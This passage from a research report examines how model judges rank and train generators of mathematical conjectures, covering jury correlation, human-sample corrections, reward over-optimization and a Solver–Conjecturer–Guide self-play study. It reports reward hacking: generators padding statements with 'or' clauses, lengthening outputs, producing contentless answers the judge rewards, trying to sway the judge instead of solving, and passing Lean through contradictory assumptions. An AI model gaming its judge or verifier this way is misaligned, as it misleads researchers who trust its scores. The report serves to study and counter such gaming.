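Under the same assumptions as before, the rise from 0.759 to 0.813 would increase the number of good conjectures in the top 100 from 9 to 13. The features help because their errors differ from the judge's. If the two sets of errors were uncorrelated, the combination would have reached about 0.85 on marked theorems. The actual 0.813 implies a correlation of about 0.4 between them.

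Much of this gain depends on proofs, which open conjectures don't have. In Gangloff's research papers, features of the statement alone added nothing to the judge's 0.669, while features of the proof added 0.017. Even a judge that had read the proofs in Mathlib gained 0.014 to 0.041 from the features, so measuring a proof captures information that a model misses when reading it. Some of these measurements might be possible for conjectures that come with partial arguments, as MECA's do, but neither project tried this.

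Programs can measure other features of a conjecture, such as the number of stored graphs for which an inequality holds with equality. Combining these features with a judge's score requires a weight for each, and finding good weights takes many rated conjectures. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten positive examples per weight, so a judge's score and four features would require about 50 good conjectures. If 1% of random conjectures are good, a researcher would need ratings for 5,000 of them, which would take a single rater more than 800 hours of reading. With fewer ratings, it is safer to use only one or two features or to use weights fitted to theorems.

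### Why a jury of models adds so little

Another idea is to average the scores of several models. Pools of models can match the spread of human ratings, but a shortlist needs a better ranking. Averaging improves a ranking only if the models make different mistakes, but the scores of Gangloff's two judges had a rank correlation of 0.895.

Suppose k judges are equally accurate, each separating good conjectures from poor ones by d standard deviations, and any two of them have correlation ρ within each group. Their average separates the groups by

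d × √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ).

For the list of 10,000 conjectures, with d = 1, this gives the following results.

| Jury | AUROC | Good ones in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.76 | 9 |
| Two judges, correlation 0.895 | 0.77 | 9 |
| Any number of judges, correlation 0.895 | at most 0.77 | at most 10 |
| Two judges, correlation 0 | 0.84 | 16 |

A hundred similar models would thus help less than one additional judge with independent errors. The 0.895 comes from models released in 2024, and today's models might be more similar to each other or less similar. Researchers can check this without human ratings by computing the correlation between two models' scores.

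Correlation between models also makes a jury's verdict look more certain than it is. In the comparison by Kambhamettu and colleagues, three models each judged 30 pairs of conjectures. They preferred the mapping method's conjecture in 50 of the 90 judgments and the free search's in 29, with 11 ties. The researchers calculated their confidence intervals as if the 90 judgments were independent, although they acknowledge that judgments of the same pair may be correlated. If the three models' judgments were as correlated as those of Gangloff's two models, the 90 judgments would carry about as much information as 32 independent ones.

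A jury would be better if its members worked from different information. One model could see only the statement, another could also see the closest known results, and a third could report on an attempt to prove the statement. The formula with measured features is also a good member, because its correlation with the judge is only about 0.4.

### A preregistered test on machine-learning hypotheses

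The most careful recent test of selection by a model comes from outside mathematics. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, used hypotheses about neural network design. A typical one is that changing one part of a network helps more when another part has a particular setting. All 1,740 possible claims of this kind can be checked against NAS-Bench-201, a published table of results, and 198 of them are true.

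Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted 30 claims and then chose 10 of them in a separate call. It was told to keep claims that it rated at least 55% likely to be true but predicted other models would rate below 50%. Two other Claude models estimated how likely each possible claim was to be true, and Yang and Shi adjusted these estimates to fit how often such claims are true. The excess truth of a set of ten claims is the number that are true minus the number expected from the adjusted estimates.

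| How Sonnet produced ten claims | True | Expected by the other models | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote ten directly | 7.9 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Kept the likeliest 10 of 30 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Kept 10 of 30 that others would doubt | 8.3 | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Each row is an average over 24 runs. Choosing the most likely claims gained almost nothing, because those were mostly claims that the other models expected too. Asking for claims that others would doubt produced more surprising ones without making them less accurate. The same could apply to conjectures, since a judge that looks for the most plausible statements will tend to find the obvious ones. A proof checker or a search for counterexamples also tests truth better than such a judge does.

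The gain of about 1.8 over direct writing has a 90% interval from 1.30 to 2.25. But the 240 claims that Sonnet kept included only 93 different ones, and allowing for the repeats widens the interval to 0.38–3.30. Sonnet also doesn't seem to have followed the instructions literally. When Yang and Shi asked it separately how likely each claim was, it gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the claims it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had dropped. So the rule worked here, but not for its stated reason, which makes it hard to predict where else it would work. On claims written by GPT-6 Astra, the rule did better than choosing the likeliest claims on this benchmark but not on a second one.

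Excess truth isn't interest either. A claim can surprise two language models and still not matter to anybody.

### Correcting the average with a small human sample

Model judges often rate too generously. If a researcher wants to know how good a generator's output is on average, a small random sample rated by mathematicians can correct the model's figure:

corrected average = model's average over all conjectures + average of (human − model) over the sample.

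Suppose a model's ratings of all 10,000 conjectures average 5.6 out of 10. A panel then rates ten conjectures drawn at random.

| Conjecture | Model | Panel | Panel − model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | −1 |

The differences average −2.0, so the corrected average is 5.6 − 2.0 = 3.6. Their standard deviation is 1.15, which gives a standard error of 1.15/√10, or 0.37. For ten observations, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way, so it runs from 2.8 to 4.4. The model's own average of 5.6 is well outside it. (The average over all 10,000 has no sampling error, because the model rated every conjecture.)

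Using only the panel's ratings would give 4.0, with an interval from 3.0 to 5.0. Adding the model's scores narrows the interval by almost a fifth, about as much as having the panel rate five more conjectures would. The scores help because they agree fairly well with the panel's ratings in this sample, with a correlation of 0.61.

With a worse judge, the correction can widen the interval. If human and model ratings are equally spread out, the correction narrows the interval only when their correlation is above 0.5. The best model in Mishra and colleagues' test on model-written problems reached 0.336, which would make the interval 15% wider than using human ratings alone. Giving the model's scores less weight fixes this. With the best weight, a correlation of r reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction r², which is 36% for a correlation of 0.6 but only 11% for 0.336.

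The sample has to come from the whole list. Conjectures reach the top partly because the judge overrated them, so the gap between human and model ratings is usually larger there. Subtracting 2.0 from every score doesn't change the ranking, so a researcher can use the correction to judge whether a generator's output is good on average, but not to choose which conjectures to read.

### Dividing the experts' time

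It is sensible for experts to read some conjectures from the top of the judge's list and some chosen at random. Reading only the top would never show them which good conjectures the judge misses, while reading only at random would turn up almost no good ones. Suppose there is time for 300 readings of the 10,000 conjectures.

1. Group near-duplicates and have a person choose one from each group, so that variations on a single idea don't fill the shortlist.
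2. Divide the list into bands by score. Read everything in the top band and a random sample from each of the others.
3. Shuffle the 300 conjectures and hide the scores, as with any panel.
4. Have a second person read every conjecture that the first reader liked, without knowing the first reader's opinion.
5. Estimate how many good conjectures remain. If readers saw one in nine of a band, each good conjecture they found there stands for nine.

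With the judge from the first example, and no duplicates, the readings would turn out as follows on average.

| Band | Conjectures | Readings | Good ones found | Each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1–100 | 100 | 100 | 8.7 | 1 |
| Ranks 101–1,000 | 900 | 100 | 3.3 | 9 |
| Ranks 1,001–10,000 | 9,000 | 100 | 0.7 | 90 |

This finds about 13 good conjectures, while reading the top 300 would find 18. But it lets the researcher check whether good conjectures are really more common near the top of the judge's ranking, and it may turn up a few that the judge marked down for unfamiliar wording.

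The second reading in step 4 matters most in the lowest band, because the low base rate of good conjectures affects human readers too. If a reader wrongly approves 5% of poor conjectures, the lowest band produces about five false finds for every 0.7 real ones. Each find stands for 90 conjectures, so the researcher would overestimate the number of good conjectures in the band by about 450. A second reader whose mistakes are independent of the first's would remove nearly all of the false finds, and would need to read only the five or six conjectures that the first reader approved.

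Even then, one round gives a very rough estimate for the lowest band. About half the time, 100 readings there will turn up no good conjectures, a result still compatible with as many as 270 good ones among the 9,000. Combining several batches from the same generator and judge improves the estimate.

Experts can also use the results from one batch to decide what to read in the next. If the middle band yields good conjectures about as often as the top one, the judge isn't helping, and they might as well read at random. If the top band yields them much more often, they can spend more of their time on it. They should always read some conjectures at random, because a judge that worked on one generator's output may fail on another's, and they won't notice this if they read only the top of the list.

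## Training a generator on a judge's scores

Researchers can use a judge's scores to train the generator as well as to sort existing conjectures. The most common method is reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces many conjectures, the judge scores them, and an update makes conjectures like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some conjectures score highly because the judge overrates them, and training makes these more common along with the good ones.

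Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a researcher can also reach the same errors by generating many candidates and keeping those the judge scores highest, or by revising the generator's instructions until the scores improve. In one deployed system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. Chen and Jiang's earlier system, in which a generator revises a problem until an evaluator accepts it, runs the same risk.

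Over-optimization means raising a judge's score until it no longer tracks the quality it was meant to measure. How soon this happens depends mainly on how large the judge's rare errors can be.

### When searching harder still helps

Suppose that scores and quality, both measured in standard deviations from the average, are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6. A conjecture with score s then has an expected quality of 0.6s. A researcher generates several conjectures and keeps the one with the highest score.

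| Conjectures generated | Expected score of the best | Its expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Quality keeps rising as the search grows, so the larger search is worthwhile. But the gap between the judge's score and quality also grows, from 1.0 in the first row to more than 1.5 in the second. Anyone who uses the score to measure progress will therefore overstate it by a growing amount.

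In this mild case, multiplying the score by 0.6 corrects the exaggeration. But it is hard to know whether the 0.6 still holds for the highest scores, because a panel that rates 100 random conjectures will probably see nothing like the top-scoring one of 10,000. A correlation of 0.6 may also be too high. With the 0.336 that Mishra and colleagues found for model-written problems, the top-scoring conjecture of 10,000 would have an expected quality of only 1.3.

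### When a few errors are enormous

Now suppose that the score equals quality plus an error that is usually small but occasionally huge. Quality still follows a normal curve, and the error is unrelated to it. The error is never negative, and it exceeds t in one in every 40t² conjectures. It therefore exceeds 5 in one conjecture in 1,000 and 10 in one in 4,000, while quality exceeds 5 in only about one in 3.5 million.

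| Keep conjectures that score above | Their average quality |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

A conjecture that scores just above 2 is usually good, but a score above 10 almost always comes from a large error in the judge's score. Because that error is unrelated to quality, conjectures scoring above 10 are barely better than the average of 0. Requiring higher scores therefore removes nearly all of the gain in quality.

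*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the cut-off eventually brings expected quality back to the average. If the error is still independent but has a sufficiently light tail, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

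Kwa and colleagues then measured two reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. They tested one of the two on text written by a language model, and its scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that its errors were too. This is only partly reassuring, because the favorable theorem requires independent errors, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent.

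A judge that rates conjectures from 0 to 10 can be off by at most 10 points, so the unfavorable theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But once the generator finds a kind of worthless statement that always gets a 10, no good conjecture can outscore it.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so they treated a large reward model's scores as true quality. The large model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday requests. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller models' scores. True quality rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

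They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. For picking the best of n outputs, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in true quality, R, closely followed

- R = d(α − βd) for picking the best of n;
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

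Here α describes the initial improvement and β the later damage, and both depend on the reward model. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives these results.

| Outputs to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best of 10,000 is now worse than the best of 150, unlike in the jointly normal example. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs and then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

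Independent normal errors could not produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to optimized outputs being unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length even when extra words no longer help. A judge of conjectures could similarly keep rewarding generality when it no longer makes a conjecture better.

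Larger reward models and more data both gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. At ten minutes per comparison, a mathematician would need about 333 hours to make 2,000. The models are old and the task was not mathematics, so the shape of the curves is a better guide than the exact numbers.

### A Solver, a Conjecturer and a Guide

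Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test on conjectures in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They aimed to prove as many as possible of 3,323 Lean problems, from school to undergraduate level. The model couldn't learn directly from some of these problems because it never found a proof that training could reward, so they had a second model write easier statements as stepping stones.

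Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B took the roles of Solver, Conjecturer and Guide. Each round went as follows.

1. For every target problem that the Solver had not yet proved, the Conjecturer wrote a simpler related statement.
2. The Solver tried eight times to prove each target and each new statement, and Lean checked the proofs.
3. The Guide, a model judge, scored each new statement.
4. Correct proofs trained the Solver, and the new statements' rewards trained the Conjecturer.

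The Conjecturer's reward was the solve-rate reward multiplied by the Guide's score. The solve-rate reward was zero if the Solver never proved the statement, or if the statement was among the easiest 30% of its batch. Otherwise it was 1 minus the share of the Solver's attempts that succeeded, which favored statements that were hard but provable.

The Guide rated relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and marked redundant assumptions with a 1. These combined into

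Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a score of zero whenever complexity was 3 or 4. Two invented statements show the effect.

| Statement | Proofs found | Solve-rate reward | Guide's ratings | Guide score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short lemma | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | relevance 4, complexity 1, redundancy 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Four unrelated claims joined by "or" | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | relevance 4, complexity 4, redundancy 0 | 0 | 0 |

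Without the Guide, the second statement would receive a higher reward than the first. A generator can easily exploit a reward for difficulty by adding alternatives with "or", because an added alternative can make a proof harder to find but can never make a true statement false.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, over 80% of the Conjecturer's statements ended up with either-or conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of the target problems' conclusions. The Solver had more provable statements to learn from but proved fewer targets. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

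Bailey and colleagues also fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of targets it would eventually prove. The estimates were 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, both much higher than for training on the targets alone. A version with an untrained Conjecturer did better than training on the targets alone but worse than the other two, because the Solver soon learned to prove everything the Conjecturer tended to write. Training the Conjecturer on a flawed reward therefore worked better than not training it.

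### How much credit the Guide deserves

On a favorable reading, the Guide, a small and imperfect model judge, kept a generator from collapsing over 200 rounds of training. The evidence is independent of the Guide's scores, because Lean checked the proofs and the targets were fixed in advance. The Guide's average score started high and stayed high, and the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training.

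The difference between the fitted limits is less convincing. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main curve to random halves of its data, the limit had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. If the other limit is equally uncertain and the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.6 points, which is as large as the difference.

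The small gap also means that proving success is a poor way to detect bad conjectures. The Conjecturer's output had become almost unreadable, yet the estimated loss in proving success was under two points. The unreadable output would have mattered far more to a mathematician who wanted to read the conjectures.

There are stronger reasons not to treat the Guide as a judge of interest. Its rubric came from the researchers, who read the generated problems during a long trial run, noted their flaws and told the Guide to mark those flaws down. The final rubric names either-or conclusions, so their rarity shows that the Guide could follow an instruction, not that it could recognize bad mathematics unaided. The Guide also stayed frozen while the generator trained, and Bailey and colleagues expect that it would have to learn too for the hardest problems.

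The Guide also had an easier task than a judge of interest, because it had a known target and judged whether a statement would help to prove that target. Recognizing cluttered statements is also much easier than choosing among tidy versions of one idea. When Gangloff's judge had to make that choice, it preferred a variant to the real theorem more than half the time.

Asking for interesting conjectures doesn't seem to be enough. In another version, the Conjecturer worked without a target or a Guide. Its prompt asked for a theorem that was "interesting and mathematically meaningful", but its reward depended only on the solve rate. It wrote many difficult problems, and the Solver did no better than when trained on the targets alone.

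### Research ideas without ideas

Studies of research-idea generation come closer to rating interest, and their judges have failed more badly. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer research questions in machine learning. A model judge compared each answer with the abstract of a published paper and gave a reward of 0 or 1. In one run, the average reward rose from near zero to about 1.0 even though the answers contained no substantive ideas, because the judge was crediting the generator with content it had supplied itself. Other runs produced answers that were very long, vague or full of irrelevant detail.

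Length was also a problem for Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to write research plans, and a frozen copy of the original model checked each plan against a rubric drawn from a published paper. In early experiments the plans became much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on every item in a rubric. A strict length limit dealt with this, and machine learning experts then preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals.

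That is evidence that training on a judge's scores can produce work that people consider better. But the judge checked a list of specific requirements, and Goel and colleagues deliberately left judgments of novelty and value to human researchers. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) instead trains a generator on a learned measure of impact. It reports more impactful ideas, but the evaluators that confirmed the gain were also models and might share the training reward's errors.

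### Remedies and their limits

Several judges can catch errors that one judge misses. Salimi and colleagues replaced their single judge with three copies of one model. Two analyze and debate the idea, and the third decides. They tested both arrangements on 177 answers that seven experts had labeled.

| Judge | Accepted answers that were good | Good answers that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked once | 85% | 49% |
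| Two analysts and a decider | 100% | 30% |

The researchers accepted the drop in the last column because training reinforces every bad answer that a judge lets through. The 100% is uncertain because the published figures imply that the committee accepted only about 17 answers, so its true error rate could still be as high as 16%. The researchers also used the same 177 answers to choose the committee's design. For conjectures, the 70% of good answers that the committee rejected may matter more, because a generator could learn to avoid the unusual kinds of conjecture that the committee turns down.

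Experts then rated ideas for 30 open research questions from 1 to 5. The trained model scored higher than the original on novelty (3.43 against 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), and slightly lower on feasibility. However, the trained model had chosen the best of ten ideas for each question, so training doesn't account for all of the improvement.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) offers more direct evidence from problems whose answers could be checked. With a single generator and a judge, rewards rose while accuracy fell. The generator increasingly tried to influence the judge instead of solving the problem, and one such tactic appeared in about 90% of its answers less than a third of the way through training. When two models debated before the judge, the judge's reliability stayed stable. Averaging similar models would probably help less, for the same reason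 that it adds little to a shortlist.

**Pessimistic scoring** subtracts points when a judge is on unfamiliar ground:

cautious score = judge's score − λ × unfamiliarity,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured unfamiliarity by training a small network to predict a reward model's internal signals on typical answers. Large prediction errors then mark unusual answers. They tested the method by choosing among up to 512 answers to each problem.

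| Problems | Plain score: peak accuracy, then accuracy at 512 | Cautious score: peak accuracy, then accuracy at 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The small network had trained only on GSM8K, and pessimism helped less on the other two sets. The bigger objection to using it for conjectures is that an unusual conjecture may be exactly what a mathematician wants, whereas unusual answers to a school problem are mostly wrong. Pessimism would strengthen a judge's preference for familiar statements, so it suits generating exercises better than generating research conjectures.

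Multiplying the judge's score by a checkable factor, such as whether Lean accepts a proof, prevents statements that fail the check from earning a reward. Adding the two is less safe because a high score from the judge can make up for a zero on the check. But *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) shows that models can also pass a checkable test without doing what it was meant to measure. In Lean, for example, anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so an accepted proof may establish nothing of interest. The either-or conclusions also passed Lean's check. A checkable factor limits how bad the output can get, but the judge's score is still needed to assess whether a statement is interesting.

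Salimi and colleagues repaired their judge's flaws by hand, going through more than fifty versions of its instructions. Such repairs may fit only the examples that prompted them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software projects used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Correcting for a single symptom, such as length, may not help either. The length limit worked for Goel and colleagues, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a length correction did not reduce over-optimization and might have worsened it.

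**Fresh human ratings** address the cause, because they cover the kinds of conjecture the generator has recently learned to write. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, and training a new reward model on new human ratings before each one, adds βd log k to true quality. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

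Collecting more ratings in advance seems to help much less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 set-up with newer models and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true quality grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), raising M from 2,000 to 20,000 increases the gain by only about 14%, while the mathematicians' time rises from 333 hours to 3,333. Those hours would be better spent rating the generator's latest output in several rounds.

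**Stopping early** is the easiest remedy. Many training methods include a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping sooner. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the right stopping point changes as ratings accumulate. When picking the best of n candidates, n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The theory doesn't give the best stopping point for a particular judge, so a researcher has to find it with human ratings.

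Suppose the panel's ratings of individual conjectures have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point fall in the average rating between two versions of the generator, at the usual 5% significance level, the panel would have to rate about 140 conjectures from each version. With fewer, the researcher could easily mistake a lucky sample for progress.

### Signs of trouble

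Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, could predict which flaw in a judge a generator would exploit first. They multiplied how often the generator produced the flawed output before training by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The judge's overall accuracy did not predict this. Before training, a researcher should therefore test the judge on the flawed outputs that the particular generator often produces, as well as on a general set of examples.

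During training, these signs deserve attention.

| Sign | What to track | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's score rises but quality doesn't | panel ratings, or scores from a judge that plays no part in training | Gao and colleagues; Wahi |
| Statements become longer or more tangled | length and number of clauses, compared with human conjectures | Bailey and colleagues, without the Guide |
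| One form of statement takes over | the share of output with the same logical shape | Bailey and colleagues, without the Guide |
| Nearly everything gets the top score | the full distribution of scores | Salimi and colleagues |
| The judge becomes less reliable | its agreement with human labels on the latest output | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* |
| More output passes the automatic checks, with no further benefit | target problems solved, or conjectures that mathematicians choose to pursue | Bailey and colleagues, without the Guide |

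None of these signs proves that something is wrong, since good conjectures can also be long or share a form. Salimi and colleagues found the empty answers by reading the answers that scored highest. A mathematician can do the same with conjectures, and at ten minutes each, reading the top 20 from one version of the generator takes under three and a half hours.

A judge that plays no part in training stops being useful if the researcher keeps whichever version of the generator that judge scores highest. The judge's errors then begin to shape the output, as the training judge's errors already do.
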